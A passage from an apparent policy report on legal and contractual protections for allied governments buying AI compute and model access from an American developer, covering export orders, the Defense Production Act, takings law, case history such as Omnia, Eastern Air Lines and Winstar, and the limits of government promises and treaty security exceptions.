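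Dutch and Chinese courts are now in direct conflict. Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan in May, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over the company. In August it announced that the Dongguan court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and another business. On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims and not to enforce a new Chinese preservation order, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported.

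Nexperia has sued Wingtech, its Chinese business and Zhang in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The court-appointed officials running the company are looking for investors. They deny planning to split it up, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

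### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

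China began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus almost immediately and later blocked it on national-security grounds, even though Meta is American and Manus was in Singapore. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, reportedly ordered Meta to reverse the purchase, according to Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

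By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. It gave some users less than two weeks, until 23 August, to back up their work before it deleted data they had created since the purchase. These users had no part in the ownership dispute.

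Manus was running independently by September, though its future ownership was unsettled, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Its current address was a poor guide to which governments could interfere, so a customer would have had to ask where the company had developed its technology and where its founders came from. The partners should ask the same questions about any small company the developer buys and builds into its service.

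### When a copy in a partner country helps

The Rotterdam copy helps most if the US government takes over the main cluster or forbids the developer from serving foreigners. The copy's 3,000 accelerators would cost $60 million a year at the access agreement's prices. They would replace only a tenth of the partners' normal capacity, but that could keep the most important services running.

A second host reduces risk only if it can work without the first. Suppose the US and Dutch governments each have a 5% chance of interrupting the host in their own country in any year, and their decisions are independent. With an American host alone, the chance of at least one interruption in ten years is about 40%. If either host can keep essential services running alone, the chance that both are interrupted in the same year at least once in that decade is about 2.5%. But if the service needs both, for example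 because Rotterdam has the weights and an American server checks every user's login, the chance of at least one interruption rises to about 64%.

The two risks are linked because the Dutch subsidiary has an American parent. If the US government ordered the parent to shut down the Rotterdam copy, most of the benefit would disappear. A Dutch minister might order the subsidiary to keep running, and the 1982 cases suggest he could probably keep machines already in the Netherlands in operation. But the developer could face penalties at home, and the copy could lose its updates and replacement chips, much as Dresser France lost its American supplies.

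An independent Dutch operator would be a better host than a subsidiary. If it already had the weights when an export order arrived, it could probably keep running them, because leaving a copy where it is does not count as an export or a transfer. But sharing them with the other partners could require a US licence (Section 3), and American engineers might not be able to help with repairs.

The other two partners face an additional risk, because the Netherlands can now also interfere with their service. In a crisis, it might keep all 3,000 accelerators for Dutch users. Each partner could avoid this by holding its own copy of the model. That would be more expensive and give the developer three places to protect against theft, so it may only make sense for older models.

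The partners should also test the backup. Once a year, the Rotterdam operator could disconnect from the developer's American systems for a day and run the partners' essential services on its own.

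## Deciding who bears the loss: contract defences, compensation and drafting

A backup limits the damage from an override, but someone still bears the cost of service the partners bought and did not receive. The law usually excuses the developer from paying damages and seldom makes the government pay, so most of the loss falls on the partners unless the contract shifts it.

### When the law excuses the developer

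A court will not normally award damages against a company for refusing to break the law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) describes an English case from the First World War in which the government requisitioned wheat that its owners had sold but not yet delivered. The buyer sued for damages and lost, because delivery had become impossible through no fault of the sellers. This defence covers only what the order forbids, so if the US government banned foreign access to one new model, the developer would still owe the partners its older models and the accelerators due to them.

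Most long contracts also have a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse late or missing performance. Under the Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), a clause that refers only to causes beyond the seller's control normally covers only unforeseen events, but an event named in the clause counts even if it was foreseeable. Since June 2026, no AI developer can plausibly call an export order unforeseeable. A developer that wants this excuse should therefore name export controls, production orders and sanctions in the clause. General wording would favour its partners.

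If the clause doesn't cover an order, the developer can plead impracticability. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods. Section 2-615 excuses a seller when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable. It also excuses good-faith compliance with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. According to an official comment that the Fifth Circuit quotes, the test is the seller's "good faith belief in the validity of the regulation". A developer could probably obey an order as doubtful as the one in June and still escape liability.

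Section 2-615 also requires a seller with some supply left to divide it in a "fair and reasonable" way and to tell its customers how much to expect. Under the 80% production order (Section 2), the partners' proportionate share of the remaining accelerators is 6,000, worth $90 million over nine months. If the developer gave all the remaining accelerators to other customers, it might lose its excuse for those 6,000. But a seller may include in the division regular customers without a current contract and its own needs for further manufacture. The developer would probably argue that training its next model is one of those needs.

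The bigger problem for the partners is that this part of the UCC covers goods. Courts usually classify a mixed contract by its main purpose, and the access agreement mainly provides computing and hosted models, which look like services. General contract law also excuses a supplier that obeys a government order, but it has no equally clear rule for sharing the remaining supply. The partners should therefore write a sharing rule into the contract, preferably one that limits how much the developer can keep for itself.

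A developer that is excused from paying damages must still normally refund fees for service it never provided, a remedy called restitution. But a contract can change this by making fees payable for reserved capacity whether or not the customer can use it.

### The Defense Production Act's shield

Companies that comply with production orders have an extra defence. Under section 4557 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, no one is liable for "damages or penalties" for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Defense Production Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

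Existing rated contracts, like the shield, survive when most of the Act expires, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note on the 2025 lapse. It adds that agencies could arguably keep placing new rated orders under some of those contracts. So even during a lapse, the partners could have to wait behind a government order and have no claim for damages.

The word "indirectly" probably protects a developer whose own supplier received the order. For example, if a rated order delayed the accelerators for the partners' cluster, both the chip supplier and the developer could claim this protection.

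Section 4557 probably does not protect a developer that refuses to refund fees, because a refund is arguably neither damages nor a penalty. Under a rated order, the government pays for the accelerators it uses, so a developer that also kept its partners' fees would be paid twice for the same accelerators. But the developer could not cover the partners' other losses by adding a surcharge to the government's bill, because the same section forbids charging more for rated orders than for comparable ones.

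Lawyers disagree about whether the shield covers injuries from products that companies were compelled to make. *Defending the Producers*, an article for defence lawyers, argues that it should protect manufacturers from product liability claims but acknowledges other interpretations.

IEEPA protects people who comply with it in good faith. Export control law seems to have no equally broad protection, so a developer that received a letter like the one in June would have to rely on its contract and the general excuses in contract law.

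### Late jets and the Vietnam War

In the 1960s, Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas, agreed to supply Eastern Air Lines with nearly 100 jets for about half a billion dollars. It delivered 90 of them an average of 80 days late and blamed the Vietnam War.

Civil airliners then had the same priority rating as military aircraft. The Defense Department tried to remove the airliners' rating, but gave up when the aviation industry objected. In return, it insisted that manufacturers informally put particular military orders first. Officials said they would issue a formal directive against any company that resisted. The makers of Douglas's engines and landing gear went along, and Douglas received its parts late.

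The trial judge told the jury that only formal government orders could excuse the delays, and the jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment in 1976 and ordered a new trial. It held that the government's informal requests counted both as an "act of government" under the contract and as orders covered by the Defense Production Act's protection from liability. The court thought the important question was whether the government had actually coerced the companies, and it quoted an older ruling that it would be "a strange law" to make a company resist an order until the government used force.

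A developer that delayed a model at the government's request could cite this decision in its defence against the partners. Its case would be strongest if officials had threatened to use a specific power. The government's voluntary review of new models (Section 6) is a weaker basis, although the June export order gave developers a reason to fear refusing. Courts outside the Fifth Circuit, which covers a few southern states, don't have to follow the decision.

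Eastern damaged its own case by telling its shareholders, the public and the federal government that war priorities were causing the delays, and by making a formal claim only after the last plane had arrived. The Fifth Circuit thought a jury could find that the airline had not given proper notice of a breach, and held that experienced businesses must meet a higher standard than ordinary consumers. The partners should therefore object in writing to each interruption and avoid publicly endorsing the developer's explanation before they have checked it.

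Eastern also struggled to prove its loss. Its expert estimated that the delays had cost it $23.4 million in profits, while the other side's expert thought they had saved it at least $1.29 million. A formula in the contract for calculating losses would avoid much of this argument.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court applied this to the government's wartime seizure of coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike. The government had flown the American flag over the mines and made their managers act as its agents. The court held that this was a real taking, and the company recovered $2,241.26 for operating losses caused by government control.

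Pewee Coal owned the mine, but a customer waiting for the product is usually in a much worse position, as *Omnia* shows. Omnia had a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company in 1918 at a below-market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the company's entire output for the year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia claimed to have lost $990,000.

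The Supreme Court accepted that a contract is property but held that the government had not taken this one. The government had taken steel from Allegheny, which made Omnia's contract impossible to perform. The court wrote, "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." It also worried that if it ruled for Omnia, the government would owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts, because it had taken over railways, shipyards and factories during the war.

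The court reasoned that the government had not acquired Omnia's right to enforce the contract, even though it gained the same steel that Omnia lost. A year later, in *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the value of a buyer's rights under a shipbuilding contract, after it had put itself in the buyer's place and obtained the ship at the buyer's low price. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the court also found for a company that leased water power at Niagara, after the government requisitioned the power for other firms.

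The partners could try to get closer to International Paper's position by leasing 30,000 identified accelerators instead of buying a share of a cluster's capacity. If the government took over those machines, the partners could argue that it had taken something of theirs. The argument might still fail, but it would be stronger than Omnia's.

Export bans and sanctions take nothing for the government's own use, so a company could not claim compensation on that ground. In the Federal Circuit's *Chang v. United States* (1988), six petroleum engineers had lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company when President Reagan used IEEPA to ban Americans from performing such contracts. The court considered the economic harm, the engineers' expectations and the kind of government action, and found no taking. It reasoned that anyone who takes a job abroad depends on continued friendly relations between the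 two countries. The engineers had also lost only future income, under contracts with no fixed term.

The partners would have a stronger case on some of these points, because their contract lasts ten years at a fixed price, they may have paid in advance, and allies have more reason to expect good relations than the engineers in Libya did. But they would probably still lose. The Federal Circuit also relied on an earlier case in which the government made a contractor speed up delivery of a machine, which prevented a sale to another customer. The courts awarded no compensation there either, and the facts closely resemble a rated order.

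The partners' foreign status also makes a takings claim harder to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* found no successful takings claims over international commercial contracts that the government had frustrated. According to the report, protection for a friendly foreigner's property depends on "substantial connections" with the United States. A cluster on American soil might qualify. But the partners are governments, and the Fifth Amendment protects "private property", so a court might not hear their claim.

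Informal pressure could leave them with even less. In a First World War case, shipowners signed a less profitable charter after hearing that the government would otherwise take their vessel. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken nothing, because the owners' own acts had made the original voyage impossible. If a court followed this ruling and *Eastern*, a similar threat could excuse the developer without obliging the government to pay.

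### The Devas satellites

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity, including the use of scarce radio spectrum, to Devas Multimedia, a start-up that planned to deliver video and internet services to mobile devices. In February 2011 a cabinet committee decided to cancel the deal, saying that the armed forces and other public services needed the spectrum. Antrix then terminated the contract, citing the government's decision as force majeure.

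Devas and its foreign investors brought three arbitrations:

| Claim | Award | Treatment of the security argument |
|---|---|---|
| Devas against Antrix, under the contract | $562.5 million plus interest (2015) | The tribunal rejected the force majeure defence |
| Mauritian investors against India, under a treaty | $111.3 million plus interest (2020) | The majority accepted it for 60% of the spectrum |
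| Deutsche Telekom against India, under another treaty | $93.3 million plus interest (2020) | The tribunal did not accept that cancellation was necessary for security |

The Mauritian award divided the loss. The tribunal accepted that India could set aside 60% of the spectrum for military needs without compensating the investors, but ordered it to pay for taking the other 40%. *Omnia* does not allow this kind of division.

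Collecting the money has been much harder than winning the awards. India's Supreme Court upheld the liquidation of Devas in January 2022 on the ground of fraud, and that August the Delhi High Court annulled the award against Antrix. A US federal judge had confirmed the same award in 2020, for about $1.3 billion with interest, but an appeals court reversed that judgment because Antrix had too little connection with the United States. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and sent the case back, more than 14 years after the cancellation.

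The partners could not count on the same results. They are governments buying a service, so they probably could not bring treaty claims designed for private investors. Antrix was also a state company relying on its own government's decision, whereas a private American developer that obeyed an order it had opposed would have a much better excuse. The partners could still write a division of the loss into their contract, for example by having an arbitrator decide how much of the displaced capacity the government needed.

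### Who pays for $360 million of lost service

Suppose the 80% production order lasts nine months. The partners would normally buy $450 million of service in that period but would receive only $90 million worth, leaving $360 million undelivered. If renting equivalent capacity elsewhere costs 50% more because the order has made accelerators scarce, replacing the undelivered service would cost $540 million.

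What the partners recover depends on the contract:

| Clause | Refund | Payment towards replacement | Partners' remaining extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses the developer and keeps the full fee payable | $0 | $0 | $540 million |
| Excuses the developer but reduces the fee to match delivery | $360 million | $0 | $180 million |
| Reduces the fee and covers extra replacement costs up to $120 million | $360 million | $120 million | $60 million |

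The fee reduction is worth three times as much as the promise to cover replacement costs, and a developer should find it easier to accept because the government is paying for the same machines. If the contract had no refund clause, the partners would have a good claim to the $360 million under ordinary restitution, but they might have to sue for it.

The third clause might be unenforceable if the government issues a production order. The developer could argue that the $120 million is "damages" and therefore covered by the Defense Production Act's shield. To reduce this risk, the partners should write the payment as a price adjustment that applies whenever a government order cuts the service, whether or not anyone has broken the contract. Courts do not seem to have settled whether this would work.

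If an arbitrator divided the undelivered service as the Mauritian tribunal divided the spectrum, and ordered the developer to refund only 40% of its price, the partners would recover $144 million. The partners should therefore limit any such division to replacement costs and keep the refund at 100%.

These figures exclude harm to the partners' own services, such as late tax refunds or cancelled hospital appointments. Developers rarely accept unlimited liability for such losses. Replacement capacity might also be unavailable at any price if the government had taken over several clusters at once.

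### Protective clauses and how they fail

A refund clause works best if the partners never pay far in advance. If they are billed monthly after delivery, they can pay less if service is interrupted. If they have to prepay, a bank in a partner country could hold the money and release it as the developer provides the service. A refund that depends on the developer's cash could fail, because an order that stops service to every customer would also cut off the developer's income. Sanctions could also block the refund.

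Notice gives the partners time to move important work. The developer could promise to tell them within 24 hours of receiving an order and to say how much capacity will remain. But Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply in June, and an order may be secret. Early warning of informal requests (Section 6) is therefore more useful than fast notice of a formal order.

For continuity, the partners might ask for escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the developer stops performing. An export order would defeat this if the agent were in the United States, because releasing the weights to a foreign partner would need a licence. An agent in a partner country would be safer, for the same reasons that an independent host there would be (Section 7), but the partners would still need accelerators and trained staff to run the copy.

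A step-down clause requires the developer to provide a smaller or older service if it cannot lawfully provide the full one. For example, it might guarantee the previous model on 3,000 accelerators at a tenth of the normal fee. Such a clause would have worked in June because Anthropic's older models stayed online. It would fail if an order covered all the developer's models or every foreign customer.

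The contract also needs to require the developer to contest unlawful orders, because under the law of excuse, *Eastern* allows a company to obey without resisting and still be excused. A deadline for seeking emergency relief (Section 5) makes it harder for the developer to do nothing, but the developer can still file a weak case or settle on terms that favour its other customers. The partners could ask for a right to comment on any settlement that affects their service. A veto would be unrealistic, because the developer would not let three customers prolong a shutdown of its whole business.

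Insurance can cover some of the loss that the contract leaves with the partners. Political-risk policies can pay when a government seizes property or prevents a party from performing a contract, but they often exclude short interruptions. A policy with a 60-day waiting period would pay nothing for an 18-day ban. Insurers may also refuse to cover a risk that threatens all their AI customers at once.

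### What AI companies tell investors

Anthropic describes several of these risks in its listing documents. In its October filing, the company warned that it might face "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also warned in its prospectus of lost revenue and business disruption from government actions.

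Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A government order is a different risk, but a customer would be seeking cover from many of the same insurers.

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) argues that the filing, amended in November, may still omit an important danger to shareholders, which is that the government might be able to take control of the company for much less than its target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The Constitution would require the government to compensate the shareholders, but under *Omnia* that requirement would not give Anthropic's customers a claim of their own.

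In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that a new export licence requirement for its H20 chips had led to a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. The later approvals (Section 3) did not compensate it for the interruption.

These disclosures are for investors, who want to know how an override would affect the company's value. A customer needs to know who gets the remaining capacity and whether it will receive a refund, and both depend on its contract. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

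## Deciding whether a government's promise of restraint can be relied on

The clauses in Section 8 are all promises by the developer, which does not control the powers that could stop it from keeping them. The three partners in the access agreement could instead ask the US government to promise that, for ten years, it will not use production orders, export controls or sanctions against their service.

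Courts hold governments to many of their promises, such as a promise to repay a loan or buy a ship, but a promise not to use a public power is much harder to enforce in both American and British law.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

In 1795 Georgia's legislature approved the sale of a large area of land to speculators who had allegedly promised some of its members a share. A new legislature cancelled the sale and had the original law publicly burned, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Buyers who knew nothing about the bribery had meanwhile acquired some of the land, and a dispute between two later owners reached the Supreme Court.

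In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that, for general laws, "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". But Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that once people had bought land under a law, repealing the law could not take the land away from them. He also relied on the Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts.

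This exception would not help the partners much, because the Contract Clause applies to states, not the federal government, and the partners want a promise about how the government will use general powers in future. A copy of the weights they had already bought and received would be more like Georgia's land than a right to next year's model would.

The British rule is stricter, because the UK has no higher law to protect a completed bargain from Parliament. According to the UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority*, "no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change". The Institute for Government (2023) adds that all Acts have the same legal status, so a later Parliament can overturn a clause meant to protect an earlier Act from repeal. Britain came closest to an exception during its EU membership, when British courts set aside Acts that conflicted with EU law, but this lasted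 only as long as Parliament chose to keep the country in the EU.

### The Swedish ship

Ministers and officials face a similar restriction. During the First World War, the British government assured a Swedish shipping company that its ship, the *Amphitrite*, could leave again if it brought a cargo to a British port. The government then refused to let the ship go, and the company sued for breach of contract.

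The company lost in 1921. Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the Crown can bind itself by a commercial contract but cannot "fetter its future executive action", which must depend on the community's needs at the time. Perry (2015), in *Fetters on Prerogative Powers*, notes that the decision has many critics but later courts have followed it a few times.

In 2014 the UK Supreme Court seemed to move in the other direction when it held that the government could adopt an absolute policy on how to use its prerogative powers, which do not come from statute. Perry contrasts this with a 2013 Ontario case in which the province had promised First Nations a representative on a lottery board and then failed to appoint one. The judge enforced that promise because it was part of a business contract about casino profits.

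Neither case would reassure a partner that wanted a promise from the British government. Most override powers, including the UK's power to block deals, come from statutes, and Perry explains that courts let officials restrict their future use of statutory powers only under strict conditions. A court would probably enforce a contract a British minister signed to rent accelerators, but probably not a promise never to screen the partners' deals.

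### Three defences in American law

The US government has three main defences when someone tries to hold it to a promise about its powers.

Under the reserved powers doctrine, a government cannot contract away certain powers. Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries, then banned lotteries a year later. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1880 because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. The test is whether the contract gives up an essential part of the state's sovereignty. The doctrine developed in cases about states, and how far it limits the federal government is unsettled.

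Under the unmistakability doctrine, a court will not read a contract as surrendering a government's sovereign power unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. In one case, an Indian tribe leased land to oil companies in return for royalties and later also taxed their production. The leases did not mention taxes, and the Supreme Court refused to treat that silence as a promise not to tax.

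The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from paying damages when its own general measures prevent it from performing a contract. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which agreed to ship it within a day or two of his instructions. But the Railroad Administration, another federal agency, had banned freight shipments of silk. By the time the silk reached New York by express, the price had fallen and his customer refused it. He sued for his $10,811.84 loss but recovered nothing because the ban was a "public and general" act.

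Under *Horowitz*, a contract with one department gives little protection against a general measure by another. The partners could have a signed agreement with the Energy Department and still lose their service because of a Commerce Department export rule.

### What the government can promise: money

The best guide to what the government can promise is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s, hundreds of thrifts (savings institutions that mainly made home loans) were failing. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, and by 1988 it was insolvent by more than $50 billion. So regulators persuaded healthier institutions and outside investors to take over failing thrifts.

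Regulators offered favourable accounting to buyers of failing thrifts. A buyer could count "supervisory goodwill", the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of the thrift's identifiable assets, towards its legally required reserves. Congress banned this in 1989, and three buyers no longer met the rules. Regulators seized and liquidated two of them, and all three sued the government.

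Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, but they disagreed about why. Four of them, in an opinion by Justice David Souter, held that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply because the thrifts claimed only that the government had agreed to bear the cost if the law changed. The thrifts were not asking for an exemption from the 1989 law, and paying that cost would not stop Congress from changing the law.

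Souter described a range of promises, from a contract to buy food for the army, which limits no sovereign power, to a promise of a tax exemption. Refunding the tax to honor an exemption would have the same effect as blocking the tax, so even a claim for money has to meet the unmistakability test. Most contracts fall in between, and a court can award damages for a breach as long as the award does not effectively block the government from using a sovereign power.

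Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three justices including himself, thought this distinction was artificial. He argued that almost any contract about future conduct makes a party liable if it does not perform. He would have applied the unmistakability test to the thrifts' contracts, but found that they met it because the government had clearly promised to regulate the thrifts in a particular way.

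The sovereign acts defence also failed. Souter and two other justices thought an act was not "public and general" if it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had openly debated whether the 1989 law broke the government's word, so they expected it to have that effect. A fourth justice agreed with their second reason, which is more useful to anyone drafting a contract. Even if an act is general, the government must show that an ordinary company in its position would be excused from performing the contract. It cannot do so if the contract was meant to decide who pays when the law changes.

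### Why damages differ from a bar on action

If a court could bar the government from acting, it could force officials to let the developer deliver a model they believed was dangerous. If the court awards damages instead, the government's order stays in force and taxpayers compensate the partners. The government can still respond to new facts, and the partners do not bear the whole loss from a measure meant to benefit the public.

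A promise to pay restrains a government only if the payment is large enough to affect its decision. Souter acknowledged in his opinion that such promises may deter regulation the public needs. In an AI emergency, the payment seems more likely to be too small to deter the government. A department that wanted 80,000 accelerators for a war would probably pay several hundred million dollars for them without much hesitation. The partners should treat such a promise as insurance against the use of override powers, because it will do little to prevent their use.

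The official who signs also needs authority to commit government money. The thrift regulators had that authority because Congress had specifically allowed the insurance fund to "guarantee" buyers against loss. The Commerce Department has no obvious equivalent authority for export controls. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not provided, so an open-ended promise to cover the partners' losses would probably be invalid unless Congress authorised it.

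Payment can also take many years. Glendale, the only one of the three thrifts still in business when the Supreme Court ruled, won about $909 million at trial in 1999. An appeals court threw out that award, and Glendale ended up with about $381 million, which the courts finally confirmed in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

### The ladder of instruments

A government can put a promise in several kinds of document, and some are much easier to undo than others. In the United States:

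| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | The agency or the president | The same day | Loss of trust |
| Contract with an agency | The agency, by breaking it, or Congress | The same day | Damages, perhaps years later |
| Executive agreement | The president | The same day, or after a notice period | Diplomatic damage, and a breach of international law if the agreement is binding and he ignores its terms |
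| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Usually months, but days in a crisis | A public vote |
| Treaty | The president, by withdrawing, or Congress, by passing a conflicting law | Often 6–12 months to withdraw | Diplomatic damage, and a breach of international law if the country ignores its terms |

The table indicates how hard it is to abandon a promise openly. The more common danger, which the table does not cover, is that officials formally keep the promise but use a different power.

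Policy statements are the easiest promises to get and the least reliable. For example, the June 2026 executive order on AI disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, but ten days later the Commerce Department required licences for two models (Section 6).

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. It can rest on a statute or on the president's own powers. Presidents also make purely political commitments, which are not legally binding. The US government considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to be one of these. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, and US sanctions returned in two stages over the next six months. Companies with contracts in Iran had at most six months to wind them down.

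A statute offers valuable protection because it binds the president, even though a later Congress can repeal it. Most of the powers in Sections 2 to 5 let officials act within days. If Congress exempted the partners' service from one of those powers, officials would need a new law to use it against the service. The information exception in IEEPA constrained the president in this way in 2020, when judges relied on it to block restrictions on TikTok (Section 4).

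A similar arrangement already exists for military exports. Since September 2024, approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States have been able to trade many defence items with one another without individual licences. Congress told the State Department to create this exemption if the two allies had comparable export controls. The exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies, and a government that wanted to stop a particular AI model could presumably add it to such a list. Still, an exemption written by Congress would be much harder to withdraw at short notice than an assurance from one department.

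### How the United States leaves a treaty

Treaties are much easier to leave than to make, so they are less firm promises than they look. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the US defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on one year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's approval.

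In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without hearing oral argument, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought that whether a president could leave a treaty on his own authority was a political question that judges should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case was premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Later presidents have left other treaties on their own authority.

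The notice period is therefore the most dependable part of a treaty's protection. With a year's notice, the partners would keep their legal right to $600 million worth of service while they looked for another supplier. A treaty without a withdrawal clause can protect them even more. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the main rules on treaties, normally bars a country from leaving such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Even then, the country must give a year's notice. But few governments would sign a treaty on AI that they could not leave.

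Congress can also override a treaty without withdrawing from it. Under the later-in-time rule, when American courts cannot reconcile a federal statute with a treaty, they apply the newer of the two. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who lived in San Francisco, had gone home for a visit with an official certificate that entitled him to return, and a treaty with China protected his right to travel. In 1888, while he was at sea, Congress cancelled all such certificates. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion because "the last expression of the sovereign will must control".

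Congress has also overridden a right of veto. A treaty between the United States and a group of Native American tribes required three-quarters of the adult men living on the tribes' land to consent before any of it could be given up. Congress disposed of the land anyway, and in 1903 the Supreme Court refused to intervene. Congress could override the partners' veto over releases in the same way, even if a treaty protected it.

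A statute that overrides a treaty changes only American law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents a country from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of the convention's rules as binding custom. So the partners could still have an international claim after losing in every American court. They would need a tribunal with authority to hear it, and a treaty provides one only if the parties write it in.

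### Security exceptions

Many treaties let a country break their rules to protect its security. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers trade in goods. It lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to trade that supplies a military establishment or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on services, which would be more relevant to hosted AI, has a very similar exception.

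The main dispute is over the words "it considers". The United States has argued for decades that they leave the whole decision to the country invoking the exception, so a WTO panel can only note that the country has invoked it.

A panel rejected this view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. It described such an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or general instability. Russia could largely define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough for the panel to assess its claim. The panel then asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not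 plausibly have adopted them to protect those interests.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was obviously an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The test is easy to pass in a real crisis, but it does prevent a country from relabelling an ordinary trade dispute as an emergency.

The United States failed the test twice in December 2022. Panels in the first set of cases, on its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, found that global excess production was not a serious enough emergency. The second case was about a rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China". The panel accepted that other countries were concerned about Hong Kong, but did not think relations had broken down badly enough to count as an emergency.

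The US government appealed both rulings in January 2023. The WTO's appeal body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments to it, so the appeals left the rulings without legal effect.

For the partners, the wording of a treaty's security exception matters more than the number of countries that sign. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada allows measures that a government "considers necessary" and omits GATT's list of circumstances, so a tribunal has very little to review. A friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua had an exception for "necessary" measures, without the word "considers". The International Court of Justice therefore judged necessity for itself in 1986 and found that the exception did not justify the US trade embargo on Nicaragua. But the United States had already ended the treaty by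 giving a year's notice, and the embargo continued.

### Should governments be able to bind themselves?

Legal scholars call it entrenchment when a legislature protects a law from later repeal. Posner and Vermeule argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that American legislatures should be free to do this within constitutional limits.

Posner and Vermeule begin with a logical puzzle. Suppose Congress bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can lift the ban. A later Congress could repeal the two-thirds rule by a simple majority and then lift the ban. Their solution is to require a two-thirds majority to repeal the rule as well as the ban. A later Congress might still try to evade the rule, for example by ordering the park police to ignore cyclists, but Posner and Vermeule reply that courts routinely deal with attempts to get around laws.

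Their main practical argument is that credible promises are valuable. A lender may charge a government less interest if a future government needs a supermajority to repudiate the debt. A country might also signal its resolve to an adversary by entrenching a large military budget. Without that option, it might instead station troops abroad, which future governments could find even harder to reverse. On this view, governments already bind their successors through debts, contracts and new agencies, and entrenchment is just a more precise tool.

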